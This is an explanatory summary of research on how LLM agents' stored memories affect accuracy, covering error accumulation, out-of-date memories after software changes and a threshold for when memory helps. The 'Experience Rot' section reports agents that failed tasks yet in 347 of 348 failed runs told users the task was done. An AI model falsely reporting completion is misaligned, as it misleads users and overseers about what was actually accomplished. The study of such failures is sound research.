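Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured what happens when an agent stores its own mistakes. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini: EHRAgent, which answers questions about medical records; AgentDriver, which plans a car's path; and a third agent that identifies attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples in its memory, and the researchers compared four rules for adding finished tasks to that memory.

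| What the agent added to its memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents did worse when they stored every output than when they stored nothing new, clearly so for two of them. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent tends to produce a similar output, even if the stored output was wrong. It then saves the new error too, so it retrieves two bad examples for the next similar task instead of one. EHRAgent got only 13% of its tasks right when it stored everything, so about 87% of what it added was wrong.

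Adding only the outputs that a language model approved to memory nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver did worse under this rule than when it added nothing. Xiong and colleagues simulated the strictest rule by comparing each output with the known answer. A deployed agent would need a person or a reliable test to make that check.

Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of the error. According to Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the lesson has already influenced some runs, and a model may derive it again from the records of those runs. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a harmful-looking ancestor were more likely to look harmful. This pattern fits their explanation, but hard tasks could also produce it, because they make every lesson associated with them look bad.

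The paper's remedy is to keep the records of past runs and their outcomes, write a fresh lesson for each task and then discard it. In four comparisons, agents that discarded lessons scored 3 to 28 points higher than agents that stored them. Records of past runs can still pass on errors, but the agent reconsiders what they mean each time. Even so, agents with the paper's basic version of a lesson memory outperformed agents without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

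### When a correct memory goes out of date

A note can pass every check when the agent writes it and become wrong later. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave six models simple office tasks and then changed the software without telling them. In one case, a calendar renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The new name appeared in the tool's definition, but agents that had used the old one often used it again. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants.

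When the documentation explained everything, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 26–49% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, while agents with no experience succeeded in 88–100%. The experienced agents had mostly stopped consulting the documentation, with at most 6% searching it before acting. In 347 of 348 failed runs, they told the user that the task was done.

Written notes did less harm than a remembered conversation, but they had the same problem. Announcing the update barely helped. More experience lowered the success rate, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

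Telling agents to read back the saved result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91%, using 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was still valid. When the documentation was incomplete, reading back raised success only to 69%, six points higher than for agents with no memory.

### When an agent is better off starting afresh

Suppose an agent succeeds at a rate $s_0$ without memory, $s_+$ with a correct memory and $s_-$ with a wrong one. If a share $v$ of the memories it uses are correct, it succeeds at a rate of $vs_+ + (1-v)s_-$. This beats having no memory only if

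$$v > \frac{s_0 - s_-}{s_+ - s_-}$$

Two of the experiments measured all three rates. The figures for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, come from Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, who gave an agent either correct or deliberately wrong instructions.

| Setting | No memory | Correct memory | Wrong memory | Share that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 23% | 40% | 20% | 15% |
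| Changed software, incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% | 52% |
| Changed software, complete documentation | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% | At least 76% |

The AppWorld threshold is very rough, because the experiment had only 30 tasks and the wrong instructions caused only one additional failure. The order still makes sense, because bad advice can do little harm to an agent that usually fails, while an agent that would succeed anyway gains little from good advice and can end up worse off with even a few wrong memories.

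If an agent stores everything, the share of its memories that are correct is roughly its success rate, minus any that are out of date. At EHRAgent's starting accuracy of 17%, that share is barely above the lowest threshold in the table. A verifier with MemGuard's error rates would raise it to about 65%, which meets the threshold in the second row but not the third.

An agent that gets most of its tasks wrong is therefore safer with no memory than with unchecked memory, unless it has almost nothing to lose. The same is true of a capable agent that can look up what it needs, especially if its tools may change without producing an error. If they may, the agent has to check its notes both when it writes them and when it uses them.
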